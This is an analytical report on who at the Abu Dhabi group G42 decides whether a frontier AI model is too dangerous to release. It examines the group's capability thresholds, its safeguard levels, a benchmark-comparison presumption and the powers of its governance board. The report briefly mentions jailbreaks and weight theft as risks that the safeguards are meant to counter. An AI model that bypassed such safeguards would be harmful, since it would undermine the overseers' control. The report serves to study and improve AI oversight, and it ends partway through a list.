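# Who decides at G42 whether a frontier AI model is too dangerous to release

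## G42, its models and its safety framework

G42 is a technology holding group in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its companies sell cloud computing, data analysis, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, and one of them builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In February 2025 the group published a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. The framework created a Frontier AI Governance Board of four company officers to oversee those rules. In a document from October 2025, G42 described a different set of committees. Who at G42 can hold back a dangerous model depends on how the two documents are read together and on what their wording commits anyone to do.

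### The group and its models

The companies on G42's news pages include Core42 (AI infrastructure), Presight (data analytics) and CPX (cybersecurity). Inception, which began as the group's research arm, is the important one for model safety. In October 2023 G42 merged Inception with its cloud business and Injazat, an IT company, to form Core42, according to The National's *Gitex* (2023). By February 2025 Inception again had its own chief executive, Andrew Jackson, whom G42 (2025) also named as its Chief Responsible AI Officer.

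G42's Inception has since become Inception42. Campaign Middle East's *G42’s Inception rebrands to Inception42* describes the change as a shift from research institute to "sovereign agentic AI deployer". This means it now installs AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for governments and regulated businesses that want to keep control of their data. Zaman (2026), in *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations*, links this work to a national plan to bring agents into half of government operations within two years.

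Inception's best-known models are the Jais family, built for Arabic. G42 treats Jais as its own work. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the group credits one of its training programmes with adding 14 billion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic text to the model. The newest version, Jais 3, came out in October 2026. Arafa reported in *Talking your language* (2026) that Inception42 developed it with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Jais 3 transcribes Modern Standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries. In July 2026, Inception42 also launched Siraj, an Arabic model for government and business that it developed with Microsoft, according to Aletihad's *«إنسبشن 42» تُطلق «سراج» للارتقاء بنماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي العربية* (2026).

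The K2 models are less closely tied to G42. G42 and MBZUAI launched K2 Think together in September 2025, and Bordoloi (2025), in *A Small LLM K2 Think from the UAE Challenges Global Giants*, presented it as a compact model that could compete with Western ones. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released the newest K2 models, a set of six called K2 Horizon, in September 2026 along with their training data and code, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Combs (2026) noted in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* that one of the six can run on a watch. The largest has 375 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It scores 47 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7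 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

This affects which models G42's rules cover, because G42 wrote the rules for its own models. A G42 company partly built Jais 3, so the group's officers presumably have some say over it. K2 Horizon's status is less clear because MBZUAI is a partner of G42, not one of its companies. If the group did not help build K2 Horizon, its officers may have had nothing to approve.

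Falcon, the other well-known model family from Abu Dhabi, is not G42's at all. It comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, which in October 2026 released Falcon-Emirati, a model with 7 billion parameters for the Emirati dialect, as Aletihad's *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reported. The institute signed the same international safety commitments as G42, under its own name. An undated index, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists it among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

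### The promise G42 made at Seoul

G42 has a safety framework because it agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, around the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen organisations had agreed to them. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, commits signatories to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy it at all. In Clause VI, they promise to fulfil their other commitments through measures that include "assigning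 roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

That wording does not require the people in those roles to be senior, independent of the teams that build and sell the models, or able to overrule a chief executive, so a company could arguably satisfy it with a committee that only reads reports.

Many companies seem to have promised little more. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks on four aspects of risk management. The median score on risk governance was 20%, while a framework combining the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. That gap of 55 percentage points was the widest of the four; the others ranged from 22 to 33. One explanation in the paper is that companies can borrow established governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI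 may still need to be invented. If so, the low-scoring companies had examples they could have followed but didn't. However, the scores cover only written commitments, and a company may be better or worse run than its documents suggest.

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the French summit. METR and SaferAI, another non-profit that works on AI risk management, helped with it, and G42 credits both with shaping the parts on governance and on reducing risk. Because METR helped with the framework and is also one of the main outside sources on its contents, it is not a wholly detached observer. METR states that indexing a company's framework does not mean endorsing its substance.

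G42 planned to phase in the rules. It would set up governance structures, basic security and definitions of dangerous capabilities in the first six months, scale up safeguards and testing over the next six, and keep improving after that. On that timetable, the governance bodies should have been in place by about August 2025.

### Thresholds and the two ladders of safeguards

Most frontier safety frameworks share a basic design. The developer describes some dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and promises stronger protection if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which used capability thresholds.

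G42's term is Frontier Capability Threshold, the point at which a model's abilities call for "substantially enhanced safeguards". Its initial list has two entries:

- Biological threats. The model could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or could help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.
- Offensive cybersecurity. The model could automate powerful attacks on computer systems in a way that could cause critical damage.

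It is not entirely clear whether the framework covers a third risk, autonomous operation. G42 mentioned thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks" in its press release and again in October 2025, but its web summary of the framework lists autonomous operation among "potential future additions", along with advanced manipulation.

Crossing a threshold raises the standard of protection a G42 model needs, but does not by itself bar its release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks companies in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* to define both the point at which a model merits heightened safeguards and the point at which its risks, if unmitigated, would be unacceptable. G42's definition covers the first. So for a G42 model to be "too dangerous to release", someone has to find that it has crossed a threshold, and someone has to find that its safeguards fall short.

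G42 groups its safeguards into two scales of four levels each. Deployment Mitigation Levels (DMLs) protect against misuse of a released model, including "jailbreaks", which are inputs that bypass a model's restrictions. Security Mitigation Levels (SMLs) protect against theft of sensitive data and of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

| Level | DML: misuse of a released model | SML: theft of weights and data |
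|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards; nothing new needed on account of catastrophic capabilities | Nothing new needed; open-source release possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably obtain weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by a malicious person or organisation is highly unlikely |
| 3 | Withstands sophisticated attempts at jailbreaking or other misuse | Withstands concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets |
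| 4 | Withstands concerted, state-supported attempts at misuse | Withstands concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights |

The top two security levels are hard to tell apart. Both call for resistance to concerted attempts with state support, and level 3 even mentions algorithmic secrets, which level 4 does not. An engineer could not determine from these descriptions whether a data centre meets level 4 or only level 3, so someone at G42 would have to judge.

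The deployment levels also depend on the security levels. G42 says that its DMLs assume nobody has breached the security of its development environment, and METR says that deployment safeguards in general work only while the developer keeps control of the weights. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control and can no longer monitor what users ask, filter their prompts or withdraw the model. G42 mentions open-source release only at SML 1, so the safety of an open model depends almost entirely on the initial finding that its hazardous capabilities are minimal. G42 has an interest in such releases. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called open frontier models "essential" when the group joined the alliance.

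Under the framework, if G42 cannot reach the DML a model needs, the model's deployment "must be restricted". If it cannot reach the required SML, further development of the model's capabilities "must be paused". Neither rule specifies which person or body restricts deployment or pauses development. "Restricted" is also weaker than "refused", since releasing the model to a few vetted customers would arguably count as restricted deployment.

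### Five decisions, and four kinds of say over them

"Who decides?" is really several questions, because a company can give different people the power to:

1. Find that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it has not (the threshold determination). Test scores inform this finding, but someone has to accept them as good enough evidence.
2. Judge the safeguards sufficient. At G42 this means deciding whether a model's protections meet the required DML and SML.
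3. Approve the release. A company may hold back a model that has crossed no threshold, for legal or commercial reasons, so this is more than a restatement of the first two findings.
4. Stop a project. This power matters before any release, since thieves can take the weights of a model that no customer has yet used.
5. Change the rules. Whoever can move a threshold can make an awkward finding disappear.

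G42 has committed to revising its safety framework when a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities. The revision would define a more advanced threshold with stricter safeguards, such as Deployment Mitigation Level (DML) 3 and Security Mitigation Level (SML) 3. The Governance Board proposes changes to the framework, but the Executive Leadership Committee, a management body, has the final say.

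A body can also have more or less power over each of these decisions. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, and a safety committee is worried by the results of the cyberattack tests. If the committee only oversees, it can examine the results, ask questions and report its concerns to those above it, but only someone else can stop the release. If it advises, it can recommend a delay, which the executive in charge may reject. If its approval is required, the developer can't release the model until the committee agrees. If it has a veto, the release goes ahead unless the committee blocks it. So if the committee fails to meet before Monday, the model is released on schedule under a veto but not if approval is required.

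Some developers specify who makes the final decision. At Cohere, a Canadian company, the chief executive delegates "final authority" to the chief scientist to determine whether products are safe and ready for customers. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the "final decision" on a written recommendation about deployment. In February 2025, G42 used the less specific word "oversee" to describe its Governance Board's role.

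## How G42's framework decides that a threshold has been crossed

G42 tests its models in two stages. It starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks, and moves on to longer, more expensive evaluations only if the scores are inconclusive. If a G42 model scores lower than an outside model already judged to be below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too and can stop testing there. A company whose models trail the leaders could settle most of its cases this way, without anyone having to make a decision.

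### Two stages of testing

According to the passages METR quotes from the framework, G42 first tests a model with open-source benchmarks and some it builds in-house. If the results cannot rule out that the model is proficient in a hazardous area, G42 promises an in-depth evaluation of whether the model has reached the threshold. Microsoft and Meta also begin with lighter tests and run more thorough ones if the results warrant it.

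G42 promises to test its models throughout their life. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, quote a further commitment to write up detailed results at least every six months and share them with the Governance Board and the Executive Leadership Committee. Sharing the results does not by itself require either body to rule on whether a threshold has been crossed.

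The in-depth stage includes capability elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. G42 lists three techniques: careful wording of prompts, fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) and letting the model use tools. Elicitation matters because developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to answer a biology question scores zero on it, even if it could answer correctly. As METR points out, someone may later find a jailbreak that exposes the hidden ability. It is not clear that G42's first stage includes any elicitation.

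G42 says it "will" use elicitation, but only that it "may" test a model in Arabic or Hindi if it built the model for that language. An English benchmark could miss some of what Jais can do for a user who writes in Arabic, so an Arabic test should arguably be compulsory for an Arabic model.

G42 then has to compare the results with its biological and cyber thresholds, which contain no numbers. The cyber threshold, for example, depends on whether attacks could cause "critical damage". No benchmark score can establish that by itself, so someone has to decide what level of performance is strong enough evidence. xAI, by contrast, requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. That rule is easier to apply, but it measures how often the model refuses rather than how much it knows.

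G42 worked with METR and SaferAI to narrow its list of dangers, giving priority to abilities that could have a large impact and were feasible to measure. Stelling and colleagues wanted a better explanation of why chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are missing from the list. G42's second deployment level does require safeguards against a model giving advice on such weapons, but a model that was dangerous only because it could help with chemical weapons might never trigger the procedure that applies those safeguards.

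### The presumption at work

Under G42's framework, one of the company's models "will be presumed" to be below a capability threshold if it performs worse on relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model "evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold".

Suppose G42 has trained a new model and wants to publish its weights. Another company has released a model and reported that the model is definitively below the threshold for biological weapons. A G42 engineer can compare the two models on public benchmarks of 100 questions each. All the scores in this example are invented.

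| Invented test | Outside model | G42 model | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A, standard settings | 60 | 52 | Yes |
| Benchmark A, after fine-tuning both models not to refuse | 66 | 69 | No |
| Benchmark B, standard settings | 38 | 41 | No |

The engineer runs only the first test. The G42 model scores 52 against 60, so it counts as below the biological threshold. If it also counts as below the cyberattack threshold, it is presumed to need only the lowest level of safeguards on both scales, and the lowest security level allows open-source release. The engineer reached this result by comparing two numbers, without a meeting or a signed finding, and nobody has to confirm the presumption.

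The other two rows show how much depended on the engineer's choices. Fine-tuning both models would have put the G42 model ahead, perhaps because it had been refusing more of the questions. Using Benchmark B would also have ruled out the presumption. G42's rule does not specify how many benchmarks a model has to lose on, or by how much.

Even the eight-point gap on Benchmark A is weak evidence. With 100 questions and scores of 52 and 60, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, if chance affects the two results independently. The gap is barely larger than that, so the G42 model could easily be as good as the outside one. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about two points and the same gap would be convincing.

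The word "presumed" suggests that other evidence could overturn the result, as with many legal presumptions. But the rule doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or who would weigh it. The rule may also conflict with G42's promise of in-depth evaluation. If a model did poorly on the public benchmarks but worryingly well on one of G42's in-house tests, the presumption would clear it, because only open-source benchmarks count there. Yet the in-house result would mean that the first stage had not ruled out danger, so the model should go on to the second. Running the in-depth evaluation would be the cautious choice, but someone at G42 would have to decide to do it.

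### The case for a cheap first test

A rule like this makes sense because in-depth evaluations of biological risk can involve people as well as software. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, included trials of how much it helped novices. Such trials take time and need participants, as well as specialists to design and grade the tasks. If a stronger model has already proved of little use to an attacker, the company will probably learn nothing by repeating the trial on a weaker one. It could spend the money on testing its most capable model more thoroughly.

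Comparing models is also normal practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists it among the common types of assessment, with biology benchmarks as an example. To make such comparisons valid, the Forum recommends choosing benchmarks carefully, standardising test settings and accounting for statistical uncertainty in the analysis. Accounting for uncertainty would have caught the problem with Benchmark A.

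METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated template for developers well behind the leaders, offers a similar shortcut with more conditions. A developer using it can put off in-depth testing while its models stay below fixed scores on every listed benchmark. METR suggests setting these scores well below those of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. Models specially trained on chemical or biological data don't qualify for the shortcut.

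G42's presumption sets no fixed scores, doesn't require a model to fall short on every benchmark, and makes no exception for specialised biology models. G42 recognises that biological design tools need their own measures and that there is less research on how to evaluate them.

The template also has a blank for the role or team that runs the first tests, and blanks for a committee and an outside organisation that make the "final determination" about what an in-depth evaluation has ruled out. METR left the names to the developer, but the blanks make it clear that the developer has to name someone.

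### Who vouches for the outside model

G42's rule does not specify who must have evaluated the outside model, so the evaluator could be the model's developer, an independent tester, a government institute or G42 itself. In many cases it will probably be the developer, which has an interest in finding its own product safe. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies and found few commitments that would reduce this worry. None scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to their evaluation protocols, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. G42 plans to seek external advice on its capability assessments, but only "as deemed appropriate".

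G42 could read "definitively" strictly and not count doubtful cases as below the threshold. For example, OpenAI found that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such a system might be below the threshold, but few people would call it definitively below.

G42 presumably means that the outside model is below G42's own threshold, but another developer will usually have tested the model against a different one. A model crosses Amazon's threshold, for example, if it would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a biological or similar weapon. G42's threshold covers help with developing a biological weapon, whether or not the person could go on to deploy it. A model could therefore be below Amazon's threshold and above G42's.

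Meta's threshold would be even worse to borrow. In the version that METR quotes, a model has to "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If rival models already offer the same help, a new model might not cross the threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, one company's lower standards can weaken everyone else's. G42's own thresholds do not depend on competitors in this way, but G42 would have the same problem if it accepted a finding based on Meta's threshold as proof that a model was safe.

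G42's rule should become stricter as rivals' models cross their developers' thresholds. G42 can compare its models only with ones that are definitively below an equivalent threshold, so it can't use a model that has crossed one. The remaining reference models will tend to be older or weaker. If G42's models keep improving, they will eventually outperform all of them, and G42 will have to run in-depth evaluations. This is a strength of the rule, since a model doesn't become acceptable just because more dangerous ones exist.

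However, G42's presumption only works if the company keeps its reference models up to date. Better prompts and tools can bring out abilities that the first testers missed, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A finding that was sound when the developer made it may be wrong two years later, but the presumption has no expiry date for such findings.

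G42 could draw comparisons from the X-Risks Leaderboard, which it described when it launched the framework in February 2025. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) A leaderboard ranks models by their test scores, so it could help G42 see which outside models are stronger than its own. But a ranking cannot establish that any of them is definitively below a threshold, because every model on the list could be above it.

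### When the safeguards fall short

If G42 cannot reach a required safeguard level, deployment "must be restricted" or development "must be paused", depending on which level it misses. Both rules, like the presumption, are in the passive voice, so G42 states a duty without naming the person who must carry it out. G42 also doesn't identify who decides that a level "cannot be achieved" and is not just late or expensive.

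Amazon is more specific. Its evaluation team reports any model over a threshold to the senior vice-president responsible for developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the evaluation of the safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision. An outsider at least knows who makes the decision, though these people may not be independent.

Stelling and colleagues rate G42 more favourably on this point. They gave it 75% for its go/no-go protocols, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies, and credited all six with clear criteria that include who makes decisions. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 with the framework. The restrict-or-pause rules give G42 a clear basis for acting, but it is harder to see where they identify the decision-maker. The score may reflect the Governance Board's general role in overseeing frontier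 models, which is weaker than the authority to approve a release. The committees G42 described in October 2025 may partly fill this gap, since they sign off before release.

The two rules have limits of their own, whoever applies them:

- The pause covers further development of "the model". G42 could arguably go on training a different model that is just as capable.
- A pause does not protect the weights that already exist. Under version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic would have deleted a model's weights if it could not reduce the risk of theft in other ways.
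- Missing the security level leads to a pause in development, but the rule does not also restrict deployment. G42 could in theory keep selling access to a model whose weights it cannot adequately protect.

The last of these is the most worrying, because the deployment safeguards are no protection against someone who has stolen the weights.

### Reaching a threshold changes the framework

When a model reaches a threshold, G42 also has to add a more advanced threshold to the framework. G42 gives level 3 on both scales as an example of the safeguards for the new threshold, which suggests that the current thresholds require level 2. But it describes deployment level 3 as suitable for models "approaching significant capability thresholds". Read literally, this description means that a model close to a threshold could need more protection than one that has crossed it. G42 would have to resolve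 this inconsistency before it could judge whether a model's safeguards were sufficient.

It makes some sense to leave the next threshold undefined for now. Rules for abilities that no model yet has may be badly designed, and a company learns more about a danger as its models get closer to it. OpenAI does something similar with its highest capability level, Critical, but it expects to update its framework before any of its models reaches that level. G42 has to update its framework only once a model has reached the existing threshold, so for a time it could have a model with dangerous abilities and no definition of the next threshold. The update has no deadline, and G42 does not have to finish it before releasing the model.

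The update also creates more work for G42 if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold. Besides strengthening its safeguards, G42 would have to write a new threshold and get the Executive Leadership Committee to approve it. G42 avoids this work if the presumption applies. Even staff acting in good faith would therefore have a reason to prefer the presumption when the scores allow it, and they may have some choice over which scores to collect.

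### What a model card would need to report

Outsiders might look for the result in a model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. G42 commits to this kind of documentation, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only 50% for reporting on its risks because it offers little detail about which risk information it will make public. G42 could arguably keep its commitment while publishing a card for a model such as Jais 3 that didn't say whether the model had crossed a threshold or who decided. The detailed evaluation results go into the six-monthly internal reports.

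If a model relied on the presumption, a useful card would name the outside model and whoever found it definitively below the threshold, and give both models' scores and the test settings. Anyone with access to the two models could then repeat the comparison, since the benchmarks are open-source.

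## The Frontier AI Governance Board of February 2025

The senior officers on G42's Frontier AI Governance Board have the best claim to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to the governance clause that METR quotes, the board "shall oversee all frontier model operations". G42 lists four duties for its members, but approving or blocking a release is not among them. The board's clearest power is over the wording of the framework.

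### Four seats

Each seat belongs to whoever holds a particular post. When G42 launched the framework in February 2025, it named these members:

- Andrew Jackson, Chief Responsible AI Officer
- Adele O'Herlihy, Head of Responsible AI
- Alexander Trafton, Head of Technology Risk
- Martin Edelman, General Counsel (the company's top lawyer)

The seats go with the posts, so when one of these people leaves their post, the membership changes without G42 having to amend the framework.

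The Governance Board is a committee of managers, not a board of directors. A board of directors supervises management, usually on behalf of the owners, and these four officers are part of the management that G42's directors supervise.

It is not clear whether the board has a chair. G42's press release describes it as "led by" all four members and lists Jackson first, but Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*, reported that Jackson led it.

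G42 announced the board as already established, although its timetable allowed six months for setting up governance structures. G42 appointed four named officers, but neither the press release nor its transparency report of October 2025 describes a model that the board reviewed or a breach that it investigated.

### Four duties

The board's first duty is to oversee the framework by ensuring that it is well designed, ensuring that G42 implements it effectively, and proposing updates. This is the broadest of the four duties because it covers every rule in the document, including the presumption that a weaker model is safe.

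The second is to carry out "routine reviews" of G42's most capable models to check that they comply with the framework. "Routine" suggests that the reviews follow a schedule. If the board relied on the six-monthly test reports, a model could finish training, go on sale and be used by customers for months before the next report. The board could presumably review a model sooner, but G42 did not promise a review before each release.

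A compliance review is also narrower than a safety review. If an engineer had cleared a model by comparing it with an outside model on one noisy benchmark, the board could find that the engineer had followed the rules, but that finding would not show that the model was safe.

The third duty is to investigate reports of possible non-compliance and pass material cases up to the Executive Leadership Committee. Some of these reports should come from staff. G42 promises to let employees report concerns anonymously and to deal with the reports promptly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, gave G42 90% for this, tied with Anthropic for the highest score among the twelve companies. By October 2025, G42 also had a non-retaliation policy and an externally run anonymous hotline.

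The arrangement looks weaker if the complaint is about a member of the board. Anthropic promised that complaints about the conduct of its responsible officer could go to its directors. The clauses that Stelling and colleagues quote from G42's framework include no similar way to bypass the board.

The fourth duty, which G42 calls "incidence response", is to develop a plan for what happens after a breach. Depending on the incident's severity, the response "might involve" restricting access to a model inside the company, outside it or both. Of the four duties, this comes closest to a power to withdraw a model, but G42 makes the board responsible for writing the plan and does not identify who would order the restrictions. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 50% for its escalation procedures, partly because much of the wording describes what the company plans to do.

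G42 introduces the four duties with the phrase "include, but are not limited to". The board may therefore have other duties, possibly including approving releases, but outsiders cannot hold G42 to duties it has not published.

### The board's part in each decision

The table compares the published duties with the five decisions on which a model's release depends.

| Decision | The board's published part | Status |
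|---|---|---|
| Find that a model has crossed a threshold | Receives test results; reviews risk assessments | Oversight implied |
| Judge the safeguards sufficient | Reviews safety protocols | Oversight implied |
| Approve the release | None listed | Left out |
| Stop a project | Escalates material breaches; plans for incidents | Left out, except for raising the alarm |
| Change the rules | Proposes changes | Granted, but the Executive Leadership Committee must approve |

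In the first two rows, the board reviews work that someone else has done. G42 does not specify whether a review ends in a formal sign-off, as it does in many companies, or in a note to the team that did the tests. The word "reviewing" therefore does not establish that the board has the power to decide.

G42 doesn't identify who makes deployment decisions, which is odd because it clearly expects somebody to make them. Its clause on outside experts allows them to comment on its test plans and capability reports "ahead of deployment decisions".

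One phrase might fill the gap. Besides safety protocols and risk assessments, the board reviews "escalation decisions", a term that the quoted clauses do not define. It could mean any of the following:

- Decisions about whether to refer a problem upwards. The board would check that staff had reported what they should have.
- Decisions on problems that staff have already referred upwards. The board might then settle the difficult cases, including a disputed release.
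- Decisions to move a model to a higher level of safeguards. The board would check whether the move was justified, or whether staff should have made it earlier.

Only the second reading gives the board a role close to approving releases. Even then, it would review the decision, which suggests that someone else had already made it.

The board can arguably stop a project even without an express power to do so. It must ensure that G42 implements the framework effectively, including the restrict-or-pause rules, so it must ensure that any required restriction or pause happens. This duty would have little effect if the board could not give orders.

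The argument is reasonable, but the rest of the clause counts against it. Compliance officers often have a duty to ensure that others follow the rules but can only report those who don't. The board's third duty is similar, since it requires the board to escalate any material breach it finds. If the board could order a halt by itself, this would be the natural place to say so. The argument also applies only once someone has found that a safeguard level cannot be reached, so it would not help a board that had only a general concern about a model.

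Other companies have been more explicit. At Meta, a leadership team can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model for release, according to the passages in METR's comparison. NVIDIA describes risk teams with the "authority and expertise to intervene" in development timelines and launch decisions. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board of directors or its risk management committee makes the final decisions on risks that a working group brings to them.

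### Why the board scores so well

G42's written governance is among the best in the industry. Stelling and colleagues, whose organisation helped G42 with the framework, gave it 38% for risk governance, behind only Anthropic's 49%. G42's best score was 90%, for having a dedicated risk committee at management level. Meta had the next highest score on that measure, with 25%, and nine companies scored zero.

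G42 earned this score by naming its committee and the positions on it, which Meta did not do, so outsiders know whom to ask at G42. But G42's board has no defined power to approve releases, while Meta's unnamed team does. The criterion also calls for a committee that meets regularly, and the sentence quoted to support G42's score gives no meeting schedule.

Stelling and colleagues cite the same sentence about the board under several other criteria and read it differently each time. They give G42 50% for having people who can challenge management, because the board "can be assumed" to have that role, but zero for having a committee that advises management, because the framework mentions none. A body that can challenge managers but not advise them would be unusual, so the scores probably differ because "oversee" is vague enough to support almost any reading.

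G42's score of 75% for go/no-go protocols does not establish who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release either, because none of the passages quoted to support it mentions the Governance Board or any officer.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which would make ambitious, high-scoring ones easier to publish. They don't test this idea, and they also suggest that the leading developers could learn from the others.

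### The Executive Leadership Committee

The Executive Leadership Committee is above the Governance Board. It receives the same test results every six months, is told about material breaches and approves changes to the framework. The quoted clauses do not list its members. Its name suggests that they are the group's most senior executives, who would probably outrank some or all of the four officers.

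Sending the test results to both bodies is a sensible precaution, because the committee would still have the figures if the board played down a worrying result. But the board is the first to investigate breaches of the rules and apparently judges which ones are material, so the committee might never hear of a breach that the board considered minor.

G42 does not specify what the committee must do when a case reaches it, or by when. The committee could halt the project, ask for more information or decide that the breach was acceptable. Escalation does not automatically suspend anything. If the board discovered on a Thursday that a team had skipped a required test before a Monday launch, it could escalate the matter at once and the launch could still go ahead.

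The board has more power over the rules. It proposes changes and the committee approves them, so every change seems to need both bodies. The committee can reject a stricter threshold that the board wants, but it can't loosen a threshold unless the board proposes it first, which is the closest the board's published powers come to a veto.

How well this safeguard works depends on the people involved. An executive who wants a looser rule can ask the four officers to propose one, and they may find it hard to refuse someone who decides their pay or promotion. They would still have to put their names to the proposal, which is a modest protection. It would be stronger if G42 published the reasons for each change.

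Both steps take place within management. G42 did not give its directors a role in changing the framework, so its executives and the four officers can agree to move a threshold without anyone else's consent. At Magic, a developer of coding models, the directors must approve any change to the benchmark thresholds, with input from outside security and safety advisers.

### What the published clauses leave open

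The clauses that METR and Stelling and colleagues quote leave out much of what a committee needs in order to settle a dispute:

- Voting. Four members can split two against two. There is no majority rule and no casting vote.
- Quorum. It is unclear whether two members could act for the whole board while the others were away.
- Veto. If the board objects to a release, it is unclear whether the release has to wait.
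- Appeal. A business head who disagrees with the board might be able to go to the Executive Leadership Committee or the chief executive. The board might want to appeal too, if the committee dismissed its concerns.
- Conflicts of interest. No rule requires a member to step aside when the board discusses that member's own product.
- Access to the directors. The board reports to executives, and the clauses do not provide a route past them.

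G42 may have settled some of these points in an internal charter, which committees often have. It has reported writing terms of reference for its later RAI Executive Council, including the council's composition and how often it meets. Many other developers are no clearer. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is generally uncertain who makes the final decision or has a veto.

A missing quorum rule may never matter, because four colleagues who work together can usually agree on how to hold a meeting. The veto and the route to the directors matter more because they determine what happens when the board and the executives above it disagree, which is when a safety body is most useful.

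The lack of a role for the directors also lowered G42's governance score. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of a directors' risk committee or any other oversight body outside management, so they gave G42 zero for oversight, which makes up a fifth of that score. OpenAI and Naver each got 90% for oversight by directors. The same mark would have raised G42's governance score from 38% to about 47%, close to Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision by its management, so the mark can reflect a real difference in power.

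### Can insiders oversee their own models?

All four members work for G42, which is normal for a management committee. But G42 described the framework as establishing "independent governance mechanisms", a phrase that fits outside auditors better than this board.

Jackson's position was the most awkward because, at launch, he was also chief executive of Inception. A delay to a new Jais model would have been a problem for him in that job, and as Chief Responsible AI Officer he would have had to judge the reasons for it. Inception also built the Safety Evaluation Suite, the tests behind G42's public leaderboard of model risks. If G42 used the same suite for its threshold decisions, Jackson ran the company that built both the models and the tests, and helped lead the board that reviewed the results. None of this shows that he acted improperly, but an outsider would have no way of telling whether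 he had put safety first.

The other seats are only a partial counterweight. O'Herlihy's title suggests that she worked under Jackson, though G42's announcement does not specify reporting lines. If she did, half the board was in one chain of command. Trafton and Edelman came from risk and legal posts, which usually carry no responsibility for selling a product, but both still worked for a group that wanted its models to succeed.

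Risk managers in other industries try to avoid this problem by separating the people who own a risk from those who check on them. Stelling and colleagues apply the same principle to AI companies, arguing that an executive risk officer should make sure the risk process works but should not own the risks. They gave G42 25% on this point because it has several similar roles but no such officer. They also gave it zero on whether it names risk owners, so nobody outside G42 can tell whether a board member owns a risk that the board is reviewing.

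The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes for comparison, makes similar distinctions. Signatories must define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. One person could perhaps do two of these jobs in a small firm, but it is harder to see why the head of a model developer should also help lead oversight in a group of G42's size.

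But there is a good case for having insiders on the board, even Jackson. As chief executive of Inception, he could presumably get its engineers to stop work. An outside panel might reach a better judgement but then wait weeks for someone to act on it. Outsiders also depend on insiders for information, whereas a company officer can directly ask the team that ran a test why it left out, for example, the Arabic questions.

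The general counsel can warn that a release would break a law or a contract, and executives tend to take such warnings seriously. The head of technology risk should be well placed to judge whether G42 could protect a model's weights from theft. Amazon also involves its chief security officer and lawyers when a model crosses a threshold.

G42 chose insiders, but the bigger problem is that it gave them no published power to match their seniority and added nobody from outside management. One seat for a director or an outside expert would have left the other three members free to act quickly. An even simpler fix would have been to bar the head of Inception from voting on Inception's models.

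### The audits G42 promised

G42 did plan some outside checks on the board's work. The framework provides for three kinds of annual examination:

- Internal audits, which G42 calls independent, to verify that it complies with its policy.
- External audits to verify that it complies with the framework.
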